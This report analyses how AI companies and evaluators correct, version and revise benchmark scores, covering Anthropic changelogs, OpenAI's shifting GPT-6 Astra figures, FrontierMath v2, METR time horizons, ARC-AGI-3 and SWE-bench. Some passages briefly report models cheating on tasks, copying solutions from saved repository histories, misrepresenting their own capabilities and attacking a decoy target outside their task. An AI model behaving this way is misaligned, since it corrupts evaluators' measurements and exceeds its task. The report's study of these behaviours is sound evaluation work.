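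The same entry corrects Anthropic's statement that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic had actually used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The withdrawn chart may therefore have shown results on puzzles the model had already seen, which would make them a poor guide to its ability on new ones. Anthropic adds that all the reported numbers come from the semi-private set, which presumably describes the card after the chart was replaced. Anthropic is open about the cause of the error, but readers can't tell from the correction how much the scores changed.

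Anthropic replaced another chart, which plotted BrowseComp performance against cost, after the launch of Claude Sonnet 5. In a note dated 30 June 2026 at the foot of the launch post, Anthropic explains that the original chart used a simpler method than its standard one and understated the model's performance. The new chart uses the system card's method, with a budget of 10 million tokens, automatic summaries of earlier work that let the model continue past its memory limit, and the ability to call tools from within code. Anthropic also rewrote the surrounding text.

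The note gives the reason for the change and its direction but not its size, and it doesn't reproduce the old chart. Schmalbach, in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, recalls that the first chart showed Sonnet 5 lagging behind the more expensive Opus 4.8. A 1 July update to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reports that the corrected figures put the two models roughly level.

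This correction changed the settings more than it fixed a faulty score. The first chart may have accurately shown how Sonnet 5 performed under the simpler method. Anthropic had a good reason to replace it, since it didn't match the system card, but the replacement also made a new product look better. Keeping both charts, each labelled with its method, would have shown buyers how much of the performance depended on the larger budget and extra tools.

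Anthropic later made the BrowseComp result easier to check. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to company documents, describes a new changelog in the system card. The changelog's 10 July entry adds a recipe for reproducing the BrowseComp evaluation through Anthropic's public Messages API, the interface through which outside developers send requests to the model. Readers can use the recipe to test whether the new score is right, rather than only compare it with the old one.

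A test's reported settings can be wrong even when the score is right. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic changed the description of one test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". No score changed, but anyone who had tried to reproduce the result from the first edition would have cut the model off too early and might have blamed Anthropic for an inflated score.

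Anthropic (2026) made similar corrections to the card for Claude Fable 5 on 11 June. The card had given the wrong effort level, "max" instead of "high", for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test. It had also labelled figures in three sections "Mythos", the name of a different Claude model, instead of "Fable". An outsider who checked only whether the numbers had changed would miss these corrections.

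### Whether the list is complete

Developers choose what to include in a changelog, so readers need the earlier edition to check that nothing is missing. For Opus 4.6, the February editions confirm several entries, including the reworded commitment and the renaming of a test called OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified. Services such as ConductAtlas regularly save copies, each with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later alteration. Between 8 and 14 July, ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences in the Sonnet 5 card, although the changelog has only one entry. ConductAtlas attributes the changes largely to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and found no apparent change to the safety findings.

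Other developers have kept less detailed records. Google DeepMind's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's for Grok 4 both had a "last updated" date, which shows that a document has changed but not where. Meta has published cards for its Llama models in public code repositories, which save earlier versions automatically, but readers have to compare versions to find a changed score. OpenAI has published addenda to its system cards, including one for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. An addendum leaves the original document intact, but a correction that appears only in a second document can leave the first one wrong, as in the Claude 4 case.

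### Scores used for safety decisions

Corrections to tests of dangerous capabilities would matter most. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research to help decide which protections a model needs. The Claude 4 changelog up to September 2025 lists no corrections to these scores, and neither do the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 changelogs up to March 2026.

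Anthropic corrected one biology result outside the changelog. The Claude 4 card includes a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It measures whether a model can design DNA that would evade gene-synthesis companies' safety screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. In a footnote to the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic disclosed that an error in the Claude 4 card had "rendered the scores for Criterion 1 and Criterion 4 incorrectly". The addendum includes a corrected chart for all the models, but the footnote doesn't give the old scores or explain the error.

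In the September changelog for Claude 4, Anthropic cites the same addendum for the cheating rates but doesn't mention the DNA test. The September edition still attributes the newer models' lower scores on Criterion 1 to the way they approach molecular biology techniques, and says Anthropic is still looking into it. The addendum identifies an error in that criterion, so part of the drop may not have been real. But the new models' scores on it remained low after the correction, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

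The mistake probably didn't change the release decision. Anthropic reported that no model completed the whole DNA task in any trial. It had already given Opus 4 its stronger "ASL-3" protections as a precaution, because other evidence, including a study in which people used the model to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, was too close to the threshold to dismiss. Sonnet 4 received weaker protections, so an error that hid a high score would have mattered more for that model, but Anthropic also judged it on several other tests.

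The addendum also gives some Opus 4 scores that differ slightly from those in the Claude 4 card, without explaining why. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 in the card and 0.47 in the addendum, with a margin of error of 0.08 or 0.09. On a long virology task, it scored 0.83 in the card and 0.84 in the addendum. Anthropic may have rerun the tests for a fair comparison with Opus 4.1, or used a different checkpoint. The differences are too small to affect a decision, but without a note, readers can't tell whether the addendum's figures replace the earlier ones or come from a separate run.

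Anthropic may have logged no corrections to these tests because it checks them more carefully before publication, or because fewer people are looking for mistakes. BrowseComp is a public test that rival developers and outside researchers also use, whereas several of the dangerous-capability tests are private. Anthropic also often reports the results of whichever checkpoint scored highest on those tests, which makes an outside check harder still because that checkpoint may not be the one it released.

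Even a carefully logged score may have only limited bearing on the decision. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set for using automated tests to rule out dangerous AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a staff survey. None of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job at the company.

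## Scores changed without a public record

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced its new leading model, GPT-6 Astra, in a blog post with scores on about 40 tests. Scores on five of those tests changed within about 30 hours, and some changed back. These were unlogged changes, meaning that the page did not record them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed them for Fortune from copies of the post in an internet archive.

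OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then withdrew it. The company blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage. It also told Fortune that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. OpenAI linked to the post on X at 3:32 p.m., but many readers still got an error message, and Forlini couldn't load the page until about an hour after Sam Altman, the chief executive, shared the link at 3:50. The five archived copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. all have the original hallucination rate. The sixth, from about 5:20 p.m., has different scores, so most readers probably saw the changed version first.

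The table also includes a later copy of OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra*, saved on 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model at the time. A lower hallucination rate is better.

| Score | First copy, 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | Copy from about 5:20 p.m. | Forlini's latest reading, 4 September | Copy stored 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
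| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, OpenAI's internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% (return to 5.5% under consideration) | 5.5%, with a footnote |

Scores on the other two tests changed less. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses of AI, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 56.6% to 58.1% and its Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

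The mathematics scores changed the comparison most. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points. If that is the number, Fable 5.1 had solved 36 problems in the first copy and 32 in the sixth, while Astra stayed at 40, so Astra's lead grew from four problems to eight. The order of the models behind Astra also reversed, and in the sixth copy OpenAI's older model appeared better at mathematics than Anthropic's newest one.

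The last two columns give different scores for Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have changed the score again after Forlini looked, or Forlini may have misread the table, since 83% is the figure in the next column, for Sol.

### Whether the changes favoured Astra

Of the eight individual scores that changed, four moved in Astra's favour. Its own hallucination and coding scores improved, and two mathematics scores for the models beside it fell. The other four changes improved the results of a model that OpenAI was comparing with Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a second news account of the revisions, is therefore too strong in concluding that the pattern "runs mostly one way".

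TNW's case is stronger for launch day itself, when the largest change lowered Fable 5.1's score by almost ten points in mathematics, a subject OpenAI highlighted in the post's opening paragraph. But in the copy from 5 September, that score is back to its original value, and only three of the eight scores still differ from the first version: Astra's coding score is 0.2 points higher, and the two Anthropic health scores are 1.5 and 1.9 points higher.

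Another score changed before publication. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Forlini gives the published figure as 99.99%, though the stored copy has 99.9%. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, and noted that the foundation had also measured 99.9% with a powerful harness.

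That defence is fair for a change of just over one point, but the choice of harness mattered far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, a score TNW traces to the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat.

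### OpenAI's explanation

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance".

Six of the eight changes were smaller than three points, which fits the first part of that explanation. Fable 5.1's drop of 9.8 points in mathematics and Sol's rise of 6 points on ExploitBench don't fit it. Noise is also a poor reason to replace a score, because if two runs differ only by chance, neither is more accurate, and their average is a better estimate than either.

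The hallucination rates are also hard to attribute to noise because both models' rates fell at the same time and later returned to their first values, to a tenth of a point. New runs would rarely do that. OpenAI more likely had two sets of results, perhaps from different graders or settings, and switched to the second set and back. Or it may have republished the post with the wrong version of the table. Separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, so a mix-up is plausible. The spokesperson's statement doesn't distinguish between these possibilities or explain why OpenAI's "best estimate" changed twice.

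OpenAI may not have measured Fable 5.1's mathematics score itself. Forlini writes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, and OpenAI's post gives no source for this one. If it came from a leaderboard, variation between OpenAI's own runs couldn't have changed it. For HealthBench Professional, however, OpenAI states in a footnote that it tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Anthropic's service refused a Fable 5.1 request, OpenAI let Opus 5 answer instead. A rerun or a change to that set-up could explain the small health gains.

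The public ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built its internal version from 20 serious flaws found between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI explained the ExploitBench change in more detail, but gave two reasons that seem to conflict. It told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% because Sol had reached 11.5% at a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In the footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. It adds that customers using Sol's "max" setting would not have this limit, and that the model scored 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits.

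The first reason implies that 11.5% is too high for the product on sale, and the second implies that 5.5% is too low. Both could be true if the unreleased reasoning level helped Sol finish in fewer turns. In that case, the score a customer could get is probably between 5.5% and 11.5%, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

The choice affects how large an advance Astra appears to be. Astra scored 39% on this test, about seven times Sol's lower figure but 3.4 times the higher one. The choice also affects how dangerous Sol appears, and Sol was already on sale. In the footnote, OpenAI gives both numbers and a reason, which is more than it did for any other change, but it doesn't mention that the post's table had briefly shown 11.5%.

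### What outside experts made of it

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that companies can rerun a test under different conditions and report the best result, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They said this takes companies little time and is "better for their marketing". In 2025 Meta denied boosting its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

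Benchmaxxing could explain Astra's extra 0.2 points in coding, as Forlini suggests, though Astra already led Fable 5.1 by about two points on that test. It doesn't explain why OpenAI raised two rivals' health scores. A company looking only for the best number also wouldn't have changed a hallucination rate of 2% back to 4.2%, unless reporters' questions prompted it.

The two researchers' stronger criticism is that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% could be chance. If there were 100 questions, the standard error of the first figure would be about 2 points, and chance could easily explain the fall. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation with 2,000 questions, because the standard error would be only about 0.4 points.

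Readers also have to guess what the test measures. OpenAI writes in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities "in one evaluation". The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so that evaluation is probably the same test. "Hallucination" then probably means false claims about what the model can do, not factual errors in general. The figures from the sixth copy give a ratio of 4.7.

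Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was less surprised by the changes. He told Fortune that the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. That is a good explanation for the difference between the embargoed draft and the live post, but a weaker one for the scores that OpenAI changed after publication and then restored. Chen also wants companies to report what changed about an evaluation whenever they revise its score. The ExploitBench footnote comes close to doing this, and OpenAI could have done it for the other seven scores in a sentence or two each.

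### The post and the system card since launch

OpenAI hadn't added a changelog to the post by 5 September, and the Japanese and Lithuanian editions stored on 10 September don't have one either. The English copy gives the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the other two editions give it 90.2%, a difference of one problem. OpenAI may have changed the score between those dates, or the editions may never have matched.

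OpenAI does keep a dated change log at the start of the more technical document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as Anthropic does in many of its cards. An entry from 22 September records new HealthBench scores for Astra, to correct a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests. OpenAI doesn't give the old scores there or explain the misconfiguration.

The launch post probably still shows one of the scores that was later corrected. It gives Astra 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, while the corrected card gives 64.7%. Sol's score is 60.5% in both. If 63.4% was also the card's original figure, the correction increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

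An outsider can check part of the new score, because OpenAI describes how it adjusts for the length of answers. On this test, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its unadjusted score of 68.2 falls by about 3.5 points to the reported 64.7. This calculation confirms the length adjustment, but not the unadjusted score or the reason for the correction.

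### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI made a more visible mistake a year earlier and corrected it more openly. In the launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart gave GPT-5 a "coding deception" rate of 50% and the older o3 a rate of 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI then posted updated charts on its website with a rate of 16.5% for GPT-5, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The new figure matches the height of GPT-5's original bar, so the error was almost certainly in the label.

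The faulty video stayed online, which PC Gamer took as a sign that OpenAI didn't much care about the error. New viewers were left with a wrong number, and a note under the video would have helped them. But keeping the video up let anyone compare the two versions, and deleting it would have removed the easiest way to check what OpenAI had first claimed.

The updated charts also included a disclaimer that GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified covered only 477 of the 500 tasks, the same number OpenAI had used for o3 and o4-mini. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had left out tasks to beat Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would have been about 71.5% if it had failed the 23 missing ones and about 76% if it had solved them, so readers couldn't tell from the disclaimer which model was better.

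### What web archives can and cannot recover

OpenAI didn't keep a record of changes to the Astra post, but web archives saved copies of it. Each copy shows when it was captured, so readers can tell that the hallucination rates changed between 3:11 p.m. and about 5:20 p.m. The copies can't narrow down the time any further, and if OpenAI published another version for half an hour in between, the archives may not have saved it.

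News reports can fill some gaps. On launch day, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from a draft written before the live post. OpenAI never put that draft online, so a web archive couldn't have saved it.

Page-comparison services such as ConductAtlas automate part of the work. But they help only if they began monitoring the page before it first changed, and they flag every edit, including unimportant ones. In the 3 September copy, OpenAI offers Astra through its own interface and Amazon's cloud service. The 5 September copy adds Microsoft's cloud service. A comparison service would flag that addition along with any changed score.

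Two published figures can also differ without a score having changed. In one of its safety tests, OpenAI plants a decoy target to see whether a model will attack something outside its task. In the launch post, Sol attacked the decoy 48.2% of the time. A copy of the system card from 20 October gives 55.4%, and the change log has no entry about the difference. The card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort and the post's may be for other settings, so both could be correct.

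To find the reason for a change, an outsider would need records that the page never included, such as the model's answers, the grader's decisions and the settings of each run. Someone who had the answers to the hallucination test, for example, could score them with two different graders to see whether a change of grader explains the drop from 4.2% to 2%. The archived copies are equally consistent with a change of grader, a new run or a typing error.

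Archived pages also can't show how many times a company ran a test before choosing a score. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the model's average. That difference is larger than four of the eight changes in the Astra post.

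## How evaluators version their tests and keep old results

OpenAI changed its Astra scores in place, so readers needed an archive to see the old ones. Evaluators who test many models over several years have a stronger reason to keep old results, because they compare new models with older ones that may no longer be available. When they repair a test, they have to show which version of it produced each score.

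If a version label fixes the questions, grader, prompt, tools, budgets and the rule for handling interrupted attempts, two scores with the same label differ only because of the model, its reasoning effort or chance.

### What one version number can cover

Epoch AI raised the version number of its FrontierMath test five times in ten weeks:

| Version | Date | Change | Possible effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
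| 1.1.0 | 13 November 2025 | Token budget ten times larger | Higher scores for models that used to run out of tokens |
| 1.1.1 | 19 November 2025 | A run counts even if up to 2% of its problems fail to complete | About one point on the easier tiers |
| 1.1.2 | 5 December 2025 | Software upgrade | Probably very small |
| 1.1.3 | 22 January 2026 | Software upgrade | Probably very small |
| 1.1.4 | 23 January 2026 | Repairs to faulty problems | Up to 4.2 points on Tier 4 |

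The 2% rule allows up to five of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers to go unscored. If a model scores 40% on the other 285, its score on all 290 would be between 39.3% and 41.0%. The rule allows no unscored problems in Tier 4, because one problem is 2.1% of the 48 there.

The last two changes have very different consequences, but both raised only the final digit of the version number, so a reader has to check the log to learn that the questions changed in 1.1.4.

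Epoch AI also labels each set of questions with a date, which can help explain why evaluators' results differ. When its results differed from OpenAI's, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of questions (the 180 problems dated November 2024 instead of the 290 dated February 2025). But the date doesn't always identify the exact wording of the questions, since Epoch AI corrected a public problem's wording in January 2026 and left the set's date unchanged. In one table, Epoch AI also mistakenly lists Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 results under the date of the easier set.

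Exceptions for single models need a separate note. Epoch AI normally sets no limit on the number of tokens in a reply, but for Grok 4 it followed the model developer's advice and limited each reply on Tier 4 to 128,000 tokens. It published this exception with the run's ID, which links the score to a specific set of answers.

### Version numbers in open evaluation software

The two software upgrades in Epoch AI's log concern Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations. The Inspect Evals library, which numbers its test versions, runs on Inspect. Another widely used open program, lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, also gives each test a version number. The number is in the test's configuration file, and the program prints it beside the score in its results table. Anyone who copies only the score from that table leaves out the version.

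It is unclear how often developers' system cards include these version numbers. The cards sometimes name a benchmark's edition, as Anthropic did when it corrected "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". An edition name distinguishes major redesigns but not small repairs like the one in FrontierMath 1.1.4.

When a report doesn't say which version of a test was used, readers can sometimes work it out from the score. OpenAI's launch post for Astra lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4. That percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41 problems but not out of 48, and the test's second version has 41 private Tier 4 problems.

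### FrontierMath v2

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI put a warning on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. It promised updated scores once people had checked the problems thoroughly.

The second version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1-3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

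Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. In its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and conservatively assumed an error rate of 10%. It used that assumption to estimate that about 20% of problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of those problems may have looked impossible because the answer key was wrong.

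Epoch AI announced that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces the announcements. Errors spread evenly across levels of difficulty would produce this pattern. Suppose the old test marked correct answers wrong on a third of the problems at every level. A model that can solve 90% of the problems would then score 60%, and one that can solve 75% would score 50%. Fixing the test raises both scores and keeps their order, but widens the gap from 10 points to 15. If this is what happened with v2, the old version understated the strongest models' scores the most and made the models look closer together than they were.

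Removing problems can also raise a score without any new answers. Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in v1, or 19%. If all nine survived the audit, the same answers would give it 22% of the 41 that remain. If it had also solved all twelve corrected problems, it would have scored 51%, still 37 points below Fable 5.1's 87.8% on v2. More than half of the apparent gap between the two models is therefore likely to be real progress, but subtracting one published score from the other would overstate that progress by an unknown amount.

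Epoch AI kept the first version's page online, marked "v1, old", and linked to it from the new changelog. The old page is still useful because it has the log of earlier changes and the notes on particular models. Both pages give the same prompt, token limit and list of software libraries, so the main difference is the questions.

The new series covers fewer models. Epoch AI added v2 scores for a selection of notable models, including recent Claude Opus models, and promised to add scores for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models shortly afterwards. Other models have only v1 scores. Readers can't convert these to v2 because the log doesn't list the private problems that changed. Epoch AI also doesn't explain in the log whether it re-graded saved answers or ran the models again.

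### METR's two series of time horizons

METR gave readers more information to compare versions when it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their graders had errors or a model could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect.

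METR published the old and new estimates side by side. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
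| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes in the old series to 5 hours 20 minutes in the new one. That change is small compared with the uncertainty. The upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate in the old series and 2.3 times the estimate in the new one, and this narrowing is arguably a bigger improvement than the new estimate.

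The changes affect the trend more, because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models in that calculation.

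To test how much of the change came from the software, METR also ran five models on the old tasks under both programs. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect, so its rise to 320 came from the new tasks and chance, not the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its harness and prompts suited them. On the new tasks, all three models METR compared had very similar horizons under the two programs. These results suggest that Epoch AI's routine upgrades within a single program had little effect, though METR's switch was a different and larger change.

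Such a comparison is possible only while the old models are available. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed a substantially different harness, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran two models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, on the new tasks before those models became unavailable, but it used the old software, so their results are labelled as the new version even though they were not produced with the new set-up.

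Both series remain on METR's tracking page. METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 when it removed the mistaken penalty from its formula in March, so the label "1.1" covers both of Opus 4.6's estimates, 14.5 hours and 12 hours. Anyone quoting a figure from this series therefore has to give its date as well.

The tracking page also still includes a figure from the old series. In a copy from August 2026, an FAQ answer gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the Time Horizon 1.0 estimate. The new series put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes in January, and even a 20% reduction in March would have left it at 2 hours 51 minutes.

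### The rescoring of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to play an unfamiliar game. For each level the model finishes, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

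In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on 14 April and later gave new figures for the same models:

| Model | March score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

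The best score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini as the leader.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two changes to the scoring rule. The foundation now compares models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best. It also raised a model's maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%.

The first change was a response to luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice made without the necessary information could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky player could set a standard that nobody else could meet by reasoning. The second change lets a player make up for one weak level with better-than-human play on others. Under the old cap, a player could beat the human standard by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%.

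Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 10 actions, the median player in 15 and a model in 30. The model's score on that level was (10/30)², or 11%, and is now (15/30)², or 25%, for the same play. An evaluator who saved the action counts can recalculate old scores from them.

Neither change can lower a score, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best and raising the cap never removes points. Yet GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the drop. ARC Prize appears to have rounded the revised scores to a tenth of a point, but that would turn 0.26% into 0.3%. Something besides the rule probably changed, such as the run, the model's settings or the games.

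On the day of the rescoring, ARC Prize also replaced 15 of its 25 public games with new versions. The changelog lists the old and new identification codes for each replaced game but doesn't describe what changed inside the games. The official scores come from a separate set of 55 semi-private games, and the changelog gives no versions for those.

ARC Prize puts the net effect of the new rule at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. None of the four models gained more than a quarter of a point, so the half-point figure may describe a different group of results.

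The change of leader is weak evidence about the models' relative ability. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the game's score. Opus 4.6's average score over 55 games rose by 0.25 points, which is equivalent to completing about two such levels at human efficiency. Scores this close to zero depend on very few successes, so a repair or a second run can easily reverse the order.

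ARC Prize explained the new rule well but did less to preserve the old scores. Its revised table presents the new figures as the models' scores at release and omits the March figures, which readers can find in news reports from the launch.

The test conditions have also changed since then. In March, the foundation planned to report official scores without any special harness. By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* described results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The choice between them changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, so naming the harness matters more than the April rescoring did.

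### Withdrawing a test instead of correcting it

In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, by having engineers select 500 sound problems from an older collection. On 23 February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the grader required details that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name. In 26, it checked for extra features that weren't part of the task. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

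Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the test. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The true number of faults may be higher, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. Such an audit is good at finding graders that reject right answers but will mostly miss graders that accept wrong ones.

OpenAI could have dropped the 82 faulty problems and recalculated old scores from saved results. A model that scored 80.9% and passed 31 of the faulty problems, for example, would score about 89% on the remaining 418. But this wouldn't have fixed the second fault OpenAI found, that models had seen the test during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included knowledge of the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini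 3 Flash to reproduce details of tasks or their original solutions from memory. Withdrawing the test was reasonable because re-grading can't distinguish a remembered answer from one the model worked out itself.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the test, while a team of software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

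The effect on scores is harder to predict than for FrontierMath, because the faults can lower or raise a score. Some graders reject correct programs, while others check so little that an incomplete program passes. The best score had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which reduces that minimum to 56. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

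OpenAI published no corrected scores in either announcement. The old scores remain in earlier launch posts and system cards, and readers can't tell from the scores alone that OpenAI has lost confidence in the tests. FrontierMath's v1 scores are labeled as old, and at least some models have replacement scores. Scores on a withdrawn test have no replacement, and readers won't see that they are outdated unless someone adds a note to every page that uses them.

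Publishers also withdraw tests independently of one another. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories instead of solving the tasks. In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one participant says they audited the entire test and found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. They reported the problem in the benchmark's public code repository and received no reply.

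## Reruns by government institutes and independent evaluators

A version label shows which test produced a score, but not whether the score is right. To check the score, someone outside the company has to test the model again, and how much they learn depends on how closely they copy the original test.

For example, Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6 in its multi-agent set-up is 86.57%. In a matched rerun, an outsider would put the same 1,266 questions to the same checkpoint, with Anthropic's prompts, harness and token budget, and with the same unintended routes blocked. The outsider could also run the questions under their own settings, or test the model's web research on different questions.

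Only a matched rerun can confirm the corrected score. If another harness gives 80%, Anthropic may have made a mistake or the other harness may be weaker, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

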